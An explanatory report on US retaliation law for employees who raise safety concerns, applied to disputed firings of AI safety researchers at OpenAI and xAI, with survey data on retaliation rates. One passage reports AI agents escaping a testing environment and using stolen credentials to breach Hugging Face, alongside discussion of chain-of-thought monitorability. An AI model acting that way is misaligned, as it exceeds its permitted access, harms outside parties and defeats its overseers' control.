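# Protecting AI Company Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns from Pretextual Retaliation

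## What a retaliation claim is and why the stated reason matters

In employment law, retaliation means that an employer punishes an employee for reporting wrongdoing, refusing to take part in it or helping someone investigate it. Employers seldom admit to this. The dismissal letter gives some other reason, such as a mishandled document or a poor performance review, and if that is not the real reason, lawyers call it a pretext. Retaliation is a particular problem at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because employees are one of the few sources of information about these companies' practices besides the companies themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that most of what outsiders know about those practices comes from the companies' deliberate disclosures.

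Under at-will employment, a US employer may dismiss an employee for any reason that no law forbids, or for no reason. A dismissal can therefore be lawful even if it is mistaken, petty or grossly disproportionate. This is the default in 49 of the 50 states, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The exception is Montana, where, under the Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2024), an employer needs good cause once the employee has finished a probationary period.

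The limits on at-will employment mostly concern motive. Statutes forbid employers to dismiss people for particular reasons, such as their race or their report of a fraud. State courts added exceptions of their own in the 1970s and 1980s, as the Niskanen Center, a think tank, recounts. The one that bears on whistleblowers is the public policy exception, which stops an employer from dismissing someone for, say, refusing to commit a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mt. Healthy City Board of Ed. v. Doyle* (1977), described how the default and its limits fit together. An Ohio school board could have let a teacher named Doyle go for no reason whatever, yet he still had a claim if the board did so because of speech that the Constitution protects. (The Constitution restrains public employers. An engineer at a private AI company needs a statute or the public policy exception instead.)

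So a dismissed employee has to prove why the company dismissed her, and proving that it treated her unfairly helps her little. Even a bad reason is enough for the company if it was the real reason and had nothing to do with her report.

### The four elements

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the first agency to investigate complaints under most federal whistleblower statutes. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements common to all 25 statutes the agency handles: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a causal link between the activity and the action. To see what each involves, suppose an engineer at an AI company tests new models for dangerous capabilities.

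Protected activity is a report, refusal or other act for which a statute forbids punishment. For example, the engineer might tell a federal agency that her company gave it false test results. OSHA's 2022 Whistleblower Investigations Manual also includes complaints to a manager, testimony and, under many of the statutes, a refusal to work under certain dangerous or unlawful conditions. She need not be right about the violation; a reasonable belief held in good faith is generally enough. But her report has to concern something that a statute covers, which can be a problem for AI employees. Bommasani and colleagues observe that many existing protections cover only violations of law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not break any law, so if it dismissed the engineer for objecting to the release, her claim could fail before anyone considered the company's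 motive. California's SB 53, which became law a few months after their report, narrows that gap for some employees.

Someone who made or influenced the decision must also have known of her report. Suspicion is enough, according to both OSHA and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2020), which govern complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 statute on corporate fraud. Investigators can infer knowledge from the circumstances. OSHA gives the example of a complaint about a plant's only lathe when the plant has one lathe operator. At an AI company, a regulator might suddenly ask about a biological-weapons test that only the engineer runs. If the vice president who dismissed her neither knew of nor suspected the report, and relied on nobody who did, the claim fails even if the timing looks suspicious.

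An adverse action is a harm serious enough to support a retaliation claim. Dismissal is the obvious example, but the company might instead cut off the engineer's access to its unreleased models.

Suppose the company dismisses her nine days after her report, for forwarding the kind of internal file her teammates forward every week. She must show a causal link between the report and the dismissal, and statutes differ on how strong that link must be. Some require the report to be a but-for cause, meaning that the dismissal would not have happened without it. Others require only that it be a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part, alone or with other reasons. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the contributing-factor standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that an employee suing under it need not prove "retaliatory intent".

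### Harms short of dismissal

The leading case on how bad treatment must be to count as retaliation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). Sheila White was the only woman in her department at a Tennessee railway yard. The company had hired her as a track laborer, but she mostly drove the forklift, which was cleaner and easier work. In September 1997 she complained that her supervisor had insulted her and repeatedly told her that women should not work there. The company suspended the supervisor for ten days. The manager who told her about the suspension also took her off the forklift, explaining that in fairness the job should go to a "more senior man". She filed charges with the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. In December, days after the agency mailed one of her charges to the manager, he suspended her without pay for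 insubordination. The company's grievance procedure found that she had not been insubordinate, and she got her job back with pay for the 37 days she had been suspended. A jury awarded her $43,500.

The company did not contest on appeal that its motive was retaliatory. It argued that the harm was too slight to count because both sets of duties fell within her job description and it had repaid the lost wages. Appeals courts had split on how serious the harm must be, and some recognized only "ultimate" decisions such as hiring, firing and pay. The Supreme Court adopted a broader test, under which an action is adverse if it might well have "dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination." White won on both points under that test. Assigning someone heavier and dirtier work is a good way to discourage complaints, whatever the job description, and many reasonable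 employees would find a month without a paycheck a serious hardship even if they were paid later.

The test excludes petty slights. A supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch has normally done nothing unlawful, but the Court contrasted this with excluding her from a weekly training lunch that matters to her career. That contrast is probably the most useful part of the opinion for AI companies, where a researcher's standing depends heavily on access. A company can leave the engineer's title and salary alone while it removes her from the computing cluster, from pre-release models or from the meeting that decides on releases. It can also move her from testing the newest system to writing documentation for an old one. Under the Court's reasoning, such changes can meet the test if they would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up. OSHA applies much the same test under the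 whistleblower statutes, and its signs that a transfer is adverse include less interesting work and reduced chances of promotion or training.

A bad reference can also be retaliation. OSHA's list of retaliatory actions includes blacklisting, which covers derogatory comments made to prospective employers to discourage them from hiring someone. In a field with a handful of leading employers, whose staff often know one another, such comments could do more lasting damage than the dismissal. The federal rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints protect former employees as well as current ones.

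*Burlington* has limits, however, because the Court was interpreting Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, whose retaliation clause also covers harms outside work. The Court gave the example of an employer that filed false criminal charges against a former employee. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, objected that the majority's reading had no basis in the statute's language and would cause practical problems. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” Defined*, guidance on jury instructions for the federal courts of California and other western states, still relied on the test in August 2026. Some whistleblower laws are narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations ties retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley to the terms, conditions or privileges of employment, though its list of forbidden acts includes threats, harassment and blacklisting.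 A company that harmed a former employee in a way unrelated to work might not be liable under such a statute.

### Why the causal link is the hardest to prove

White's case was unusual because the dispute on appeal was about harm. More often, both sides agree that the company dismissed the employee but disagree about why. Direct evidence, such as a letter in which a manager says he is dismissing someone for her complaint, would settle the matter, but few managers put that in writing. The employee usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the timing, a change in a manager's tone, or an explanation that shifts from one month to the next.

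The employer holds most of the evidence for such an argument: the messages between managers, the drafts of the dismissal letter, the access logs and the disciplinary files of everyone else who did the same thing. The employee typically loses access to her work account on the day she is dismissed. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that employers in discrimination cases control "most of the cards", a phrase it took from *Murray*.

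It can also be unclear whose motive counts. A dismissal at a large company may pass through a manager, a security team, a human resources officer and a lawyer, and the person who signs the letter may sincerely believe the reason is a leaked file. The "cat's paw" theory partly addresses this problem. If a lower-level supervisor knew of the employee's report and recommended punishment because of it, OSHA attributes that knowledge and motive to the decision maker who acted on the recommendation. The employee still has to find out who recommended what.

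Almost every employee has broken some rule. People at AI companies handle confidential material all day, in chat channels, shared documents and notes on their phones. A security team that goes through six months of one person's messages will probably find a real violation. Vague rules make this easier. In its guidance on workers who report injuries, OSHA warns investigators that an employer can manipulate an instruction such as "work carefully" into a pretext. A duty to "use good judgment" with company information seems at least as easy to manipulate.

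### Invented, selective and sufficient reasons

Sometimes the stated reason is false because the misconduct never happened. White's supposed insubordination looks like an example, since the company rejected the charge through its own procedure. A false reason does not quite prove retaliation, because managers make honest mistakes. OSHA therefore has its investigators also ask whether the employer believed in the misconduct when it acted. A company that fires the engineer for a leak it sincerely but wrongly traces to her has treated her unfairly, but at-will employment permits that.

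Selective punishment is harder to detect because the accusation is accurate. The engineer did forward the file, but so did her teammates, who got a reminder about the policy or nothing at all. The pretext shows in the comparison with them, in the company's own disciplinary rules, and in what the company did when it first learned of the breach. If the security team knew in March that she had forwarded the file and nobody objected until she went to a regulator in June, the breach is a poor explanation for punishing her then.

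In other cases the employee did commit the breach and would have been dismissed for it anyway. Suppose the engineer had copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and given them to a competitor. Most companies would dismiss anyone for that, so she would have lost her job whether or not she had made a safety report the week before, even if her managers were glad to see her go.

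The case of Doyle, the Ohio teacher, fell between these last two possibilities. He had argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He had also told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the lower courts held that the Constitution protected that call. When the board declined to renew his contract, the superintendent's letter gave both the gesture and the call as reasons. The lower courts ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this was not enough and sent the case back so that the board could try to prove it would have made the same decision without the call.

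That question is about what the company would have done if the engineer had stayed quiet. Answering it requires looking at how the company treats other people, because the engineer's own conduct is the same whether the company punished her selectively or would have dismissed anyone for forwarding the file. But frontier AI companies may have little history to examine, because their security rules are often new, their safety teams are small, and there may be no earlier case like hers.

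### Standards of proof and the two errors

When the evidence is this incomplete, the outcome depends heavily on how sure a judge or jury must be. The usual standard in American civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that a claim is more likely true than not. Under this standard, the two sides share the risk of a mistaken verdict roughly equally, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales*. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which requires showing that a claim is highly probable. Courts apply it in civil cases when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and occasionally when the government takes an unusually coercive step against a person, such as revoking citizenship.

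Any rule for these cases will sometimes fail to protect a genuine dissenter because she could not prove what her managers were thinking, or will shield someone dismissed for real misconduct who had also made a report, perhaps because he saw the dismissal coming. The Supreme Court considered both risks in *Mt. Healthy*. It wrote that protected conduct should leave an employee in "no worse a position" than if he had stayed silent, but should not put him in a better one either. Federal regulators apply the same principle to workplace safety complaints. Under OSHA's *Unprotected activities distinguished*, a protected complaint does not make an employee immune from discipline for legitimate reasons.

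A stricter standard of proof for the company means fewer wrongful losses for employees but more for the company. Suppose ten employees are dismissed after making safety reports, and in each case the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. If the company must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, it wins all ten cases, and about four employees who lost their jobs for speaking up get nothing. If it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, it loses all ten, and about six employees whom it would have dismissed anyway win.

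In this example the higher standard produces more wrong verdicts, six against four, so its defenders need a further argument. They can say that one kind of error does more harm than the other. A company that has to compensate a careless employee loses money, while one that punishes a dissenter and escapes liability also teaches her colleagues to keep quiet about the next dangerous model. But the first error is not always minor, because the protected employee may have been reckless with model weights. Defenders can also say that the odds would not stay at 60 percent, because a company that knows it must prove its case will keep better records and apply its rules more evenly.

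A third argument is that the employer should carry more of the risk because it holds the evidence. The employees in *E.M.D. Sales*, a dispute over overtime pay, made this argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. The justices replied that employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard of proof applies. Raising that standard for policy reasons is up to legislators, and Congress has done so in many whistleblower statutes, which require an employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

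## Disputed dismissals at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several people who worked on safety at AI companies have lost their jobs, and they and their employers give very different accounts of what happened. No court appears to have ruled on the facts of any of these cases, so the public record is mostly press reports and statements from the two sides.

The best-documented dispute is at OpenAI. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment (making AI models follow human intentions). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they say was a pretext.

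### The three researchers and their work

Much of their work concerned monitorability. Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of harmful behavior. Some ways of building models make this reasoning less informative. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they started a position paper on the subject with people from across the industry before joining the company. At OpenAI, Balesni sought commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, and Korbak investigated why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor.

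Wang co-led the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

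Balesni and Korbak also helped investigate the most serious of OpenAI's security incidents that summer. In July a swarm of the company's AI agents got out of a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine internal records about the hack. They came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Korbak was the technical point of contact for their investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

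Korbak's job therefore required him to tell outsiders about a serious failure at his own company, and Balesni's required him to talk to people at competing companies about how to keep models monitorable. Both men must have constantly had to decide what they could share.

### The search for a leak

On September 1, *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted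 messaging app. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, using a setting that automatically deletes messages. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of passing on secrets, because someone might also turn the setting on to avoid keeping old conversations on a phone. Contact with Redwood was not suspicious in itself, since OpenAI had given Redwood access to its own records. The contents of the messages matter, but the deleted ones can't be checked. If the chats were the main ground for the dismissals, OpenAI must have relied on messages that survived, on other records such as file-access logs, or on an inference from the setting. Its October statements do not make this clear.

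OpenAI had reason to take security seriously. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. After such a scare, a company would probably investigate a leaked model design aggressively, whatever the suspects thought about safety.

But the article was about reduced monitorability, and the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible. An investigator looking for someone with a motive would naturally start with the design's critics, so their safety views may have drawn the inquiry to them even if it then found a real breach. The three deny that they were the source and say they don't know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which is plausible, because companies are less likely to discuss unreleased designs with one another if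 the discussions end up in the press.

### What each of them heard

Korbak wrote on X that he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and he says nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

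Balesni's account is similar. He says he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual."

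Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

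Wang's account would be the easiest of the three to check. OpenAI's IT requests should show whether and when she asked for her access to be removed, and its mail logs should show how many of the executive's messages she opened. If these records support her account, the incident looks like a poor reason to fire anyone, but her explanation fails if they show that she opened many messages over several weeks. OpenAI has both sets of records, and Wang presumably doesn't have either.

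### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first explained the firings on the day the news broke, when a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers published their letter on October 8, OpenAI replied on X that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

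OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on October 7. The leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which OpenAI's safety bodies had evidently received before the public did. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

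OpenAI's public reason stayed much the same between October 1 and October 9, but it conflicts with what the researchers say they heard in private. Korbak says his communication with METR was the only reason anyone gave him. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini. Perhaps the head of safety mentioned one example out of several, and Korbak reasonably took it to be the whole case against him. A written notice listing the violations would have committed OpenAI to its reasons on the day it acted. Korbak says he got no such notice. If so, OpenAI could still rely on anything it has found in his messages since.

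Companies also have ordinary motives for saying little. A detailed letter about a leaked design could itself leak, and lawyers tend to advise against writing down reasons that a court might later find fault with. We would expect many employers with a good case to be vague, so vagueness by itself is weak evidence against OpenAI.

### The letter

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to keep its recent promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models even harder to monitor, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They did not ask for reinstatement or money.

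The letter's argument about the dismissals is mainly about what the rules were. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was working out its policies as the investigation went along. They say that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they then stood, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They warn that if OpenAI can fire people for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, everyone still at the company has to guess what is allowed.

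OpenAI, by contrast, calls its policies "clear". This is probably the most important factual disagreement in the case. Documents could largely resolve it by showing whether OpenAI had a written rule in the summer of 2026 on what employees could send to METR, Redwood and other companies, and whether Balesni's managers approved his contacts. If OpenAI had no written rule, though, the researchers would also have trouble proving that they followed one, and the argument would be about what everyone understood at the time.

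The letter mentions a rumor inside OpenAI that the three had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at the company raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. If OpenAI ever gave the memo as a reason for the firings, they could point out that the company hadn't given them that reason at the time.

It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers in the usual sense. They say their contact with outsiders was part of their jobs and that the company knew about it, and the letter does not claim they reported a violation of law. Current law may not protect that kind of dissent, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

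### The promise to outside evaluators

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, compares the firings with OpenAI's public commitments. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The firings came two days later. The article's summary is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it.

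The contrast is awkward for OpenAI but proves less than the article suggests. A promise to give evaluators access does not authorize each employee to decide what to send them or through which channel. The two-day gap is also weak evidence, because the security team had already asked to see the researchers' phones in September. A better test is whether OpenAI keeps working with METR on the same terms. The researchers feared the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow that work. OpenAI has said it remains committed to outside evaluators, and METR declined to comment on the firings.

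### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar of Texas had been pressing OpenAI about its security before the firings. In August he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent lapses. On September 2 he called OpenAI's answer "insufficient", partly because the company had not released its logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

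On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, about the firing of people they called "apparent whistleblowers". The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

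The letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI left those warnings out of its August reply to Casar.

The members set a deadline of November 13, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. A company can ignore a letter from individual members without legal penalty, but not a committee subpoena. There is also no sign of a lawsuit or an agency complaint by the three researchers. This is little evidence of how strong their case is, since they might still be preparing a claim or might have filed one that the agency has not made public.

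### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what information the two had allegedly leaked.

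Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had also sent members of OpenAI's board a memo criticizing the company's security and received a formal warning for it. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, he heard that the memo was why he was being fired over the document rather than warned again. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

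If Aschenbrenner remembers that conversation accurately, it is close to direct evidence of motive, but the public has only his word for it.

A third possible explanation is that OpenAI dismissed him for being on the losing side of a boardroom fight. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman, and places the firings after an internal power struggle. Dismissing someone for that reason is ugly but generally lawful, so even proof that the leak was a pretext might not have shown that OpenAI was punishing him for the memo.

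### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male coworker. She called this "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

This case differs from the others at OpenAI because the accusation does not involve confidential information. There should be a complaint, a coworker who can testify, and notes from an investigation. If he complained before she objected to the feature, or if the investigator had no connection to the people who wanted to launch it, her claim of pretext would be hard to sustain. A complaint that surfaced only after she objected would be more suspicious. Outsiders cannot tell what happened because employers normally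 keep such files private, partly to protect the person who complained.

Federal law makes employers liable for sex discrimination, so a genuine complaint would have given OpenAI a strong reason to act that had nothing to do with erotica. Executives also often lose arguments about products, usually without being fired, so her opposition to the feature does not on its own suggest a motive to remove her.

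### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2024. He was one of the first members of its post-training team, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his AI safety findings to the company's leadership, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He sued on June 9, 2026, and has to prove that xAI fired him for raising those concerns, although the summary's title presents this as fact.

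The timing is striking because a company that wanted to keep his findings from its leadership would have had to act before the presentation. But how much it supports his case depends on what the people who fired him knew when they decided. The dates are a coincidence if they decided in August and first heard of the presentation afterward, but would help him a great deal if they decided the day after he circulated his slides.

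A lawsuit can resolve that kind of question. If Kim's case survives the early stages, his lawyers can demand xAI's internal messages and question his managers under oath, and xAI can examine his conduct and performance. His seems to be the only one of these disputes to have reached a court.

### The cases compared

The table covers the same points for each person except Izmailov, about whom little is public. "Unclear" means the available accounts do not settle the point.

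| Employee | Concern | Raised with | Time to dismissal | Employer's reason | In writing? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni (OpenAI, 2026) | Models becoming harder to monitor | Board members, executives, outside groups | No single report; about a month after the Astra article | Mishandled sensitive information | Unclear; he heard a reason on a call | Letter, posts on X, company statements, press reports on the phone checks |
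| Korbak (OpenAI, 2026) | Monitorability; the Hugging Face hack | Colleagues and METR, as part of his job | About a month after METR's report | Same | No, by his account | Same |
| Wang (OpenAI, 2026) | Pace of AI development | Unclear | Unclear | Same; by her account, access to an executive's email | Unclear | Same |
| Aschenbrenner (OpenAI, 2024) | Weak security, by his account | Board members | Unclear | Leaked information | Unclear | His interview, press reports |
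| Safety executive (OpenAI, 2026) | Erotica in ChatGPT | Inside the company | Unclear | Sex discrimination | Unclear | Brief statements from both sides |
| Kim (xAI, 2025) | Safety of Grok | Inside the company | Days before a planned presentation | Unclear | Unclear | His lawsuit |

Timing is less useful as evidence of retaliation here than in a typical case. White, the railway worker, complained on particular days, so a court could measure the time between her complaints and her suspension. Most of these employees worked on safety and raised concerns almost continuously, so any dismissal would have come soon after a concern was raised. Timing would therefore make even a justified dismissal of a safety researcher look suspicious.

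The public facts about the three researchers fit both retaliation and a genuine leak inquiry, since either would produce a sudden dismissal, a search of messages and a short statement about sensitive information. OpenAI's treatment of other employees would do more to show which explanation is right. Some people outside the safety teams presumably also knew about the Astra design and use Signal. If OpenAI asked to see their phones too, and fired those who had similar chats with outsiders, the leak explanation becomes much stronger. The researchers' account becomes much stronger if the company looked only at people who had objected to the design, or let others off with a warning. OpenAI could release figures on this without naming anyone or describing the design.

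These cases are also a poor guide to how often AI companies retaliate. They became public because the employees were prominent or angry enough to speak, or because somebody sued. Employees fired for real leaks have little reason to publicize their dismissals, and some others can't discuss theirs because they accepted settlements that require silence. Five of the six people in the table worked at OpenAI, which may reflect how the company treats dissent, but reporters also watch OpenAI more closely than most of its competitors.

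## How often people who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation

Since 1980, researchers have measured what share of people outside the AI industry suffer retaliation after reporting wrongdoing. Their estimates range from about 15 percent to about 80 percent, depending mostly on whom they asked and what they counted as retaliation.

### Surveys of ordinary employees

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, has surveyed employees about misconduct at work since 1994. In 2009, 15 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation for it, and in 2011, 22 percent did, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012). The nonprofit counted treatment ranging from snubs by coworkers to pay cuts. The rate was 22 percent again in 2013 and then doubled to 44 percent, according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, a 2018 press release.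 The nonprofit's *2021 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* says the US rate had more than tripled since 2013, which would put it above 66 percent.

Retaliation by American employers probably did not triple in seven years. The *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), apparently the latest wave, explains that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative rewrote its questions about retaliation in the last two updates and therefore can't give global trends from before 2020. The US comparison may well have the same problem. The organization has also changed the outside firms that collect its data, and the collection method changed with them.

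For the 2023 wave, it surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel and gave no response rate. It covered 26 kinds of misconduct that employees might have seen in the previous 12 months. In the median country, 65 percent had seen at least one, 72 percent of those had reported it, and 46 percent of those who reported said they had experienced retaliation. A person who made several reports counts as a victim if retaliation followed any of them.

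Better data come from surveys of federal employees. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal civil servants, compares two surveys of random samples from the government's personnel records. In 1992, 13,432 people answered, a response rate of 64 percent. In 2010, about 42,000 answered, a rate of 58 percent. The surveys asked whether they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, whether they had reported it, and whether anyone had identified them as the source. Among those identified, 36.9 percent in 1992 and 36.2 percent in 2010 said management had punished them or threatened to.

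A more specific question produced lower numbers. In 2010, 21.6 percent of the identified employees said they had suffered a reprisal and 13.3 percent said someone had threatened them with one. Forty-four percent said nothing had happened to them, compared with 37 percent in 1992 and 55 percent in the board's 1980 survey, which it described in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

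All these federal percentages leave out people who reported wrongdoing but stayed unidentified. In 2010, they were 57.5 percent of those who reported. If none of them suffered reprisals, the rate among everyone who reported that year was only about 15 percent.

The private and federal surveys found fairly similar retaliation rates, 46 and 36 percent, but they differ widely in the share of all employees affected. Multiplying the three medians from the 2023 private survey suggests, very roughly, that a fifth of all employees suffer retaliation in a given year. In the federal survey, about 400 of more than 40,000 respondents, or 1 percent, reported a reprisal or a threat of one. Most of this gap arises because 65 percent of the private survey's respondents had seen misconduct, against 11 percent of the federal employees. The private survey's list of 26 kinds of misconduct prompts people to remember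 many minor incidents, and the retaliation that follows may be minor too.

Both surveys also undercount dismissals. Of the federal employees who described reprisals or threats in 2010, 9 percent said their agency had fired them. The board found this odd, because a fired employee would have received the survey only if she had since returned to government. The private survey likewise covers only people who currently have a job. Neither survey would count an AI researcher who lost her job last month and is still looking for work.

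### Studies of known whistleblowers

Other researchers start from whistleblowers whose cases are already on record, which lets them include people who lost their jobs. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large US companies and identified who exposed each one. Employees did so in 27 cases, and in 37 percent of these they concealed their identity. Of the remaining 17 or so employees, 82 percent (about 14) lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered.

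The sample is so small that a single case moves the result by six percentage points. The result also depends at least partly on the whistleblowers' own accounts. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes an earlier draft in which the researchers wrote that the whistleblowers "alleged" this treatment. In 29 percent of the identified cases, the employee had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud as revenge for being fired.

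In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (March 2026), Beri and Baker examined past whistleblower cases to help policymakers design a government office that would receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news articles.

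The study found that 57 to 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At least 17 clearly did, and the sources did not settle the question for about three more. The lower figure counts those unclear cases as "no" and the higher figure counts them as "yes." The range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 30 cases. With the usual 95 percent margin, it would stretch from about 40 to about 80 percent. Only 20 to 30 percent were unjustly dismissed, and 13 to 23 percent received death threats, which suggests that these cases were unusual.

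*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, is the largest study of this kind. It covers up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. The researchers read the lawsuits and found no retaliation in 21 percent of cases. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them. About 16 percent described harassment, 10 percent threats and 6 percent demotion.

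| Source | People covered | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR Impact, on the 2011 US survey | Employees who had reported misconduct | Any retaliation they perceived, including snubs | 22% |
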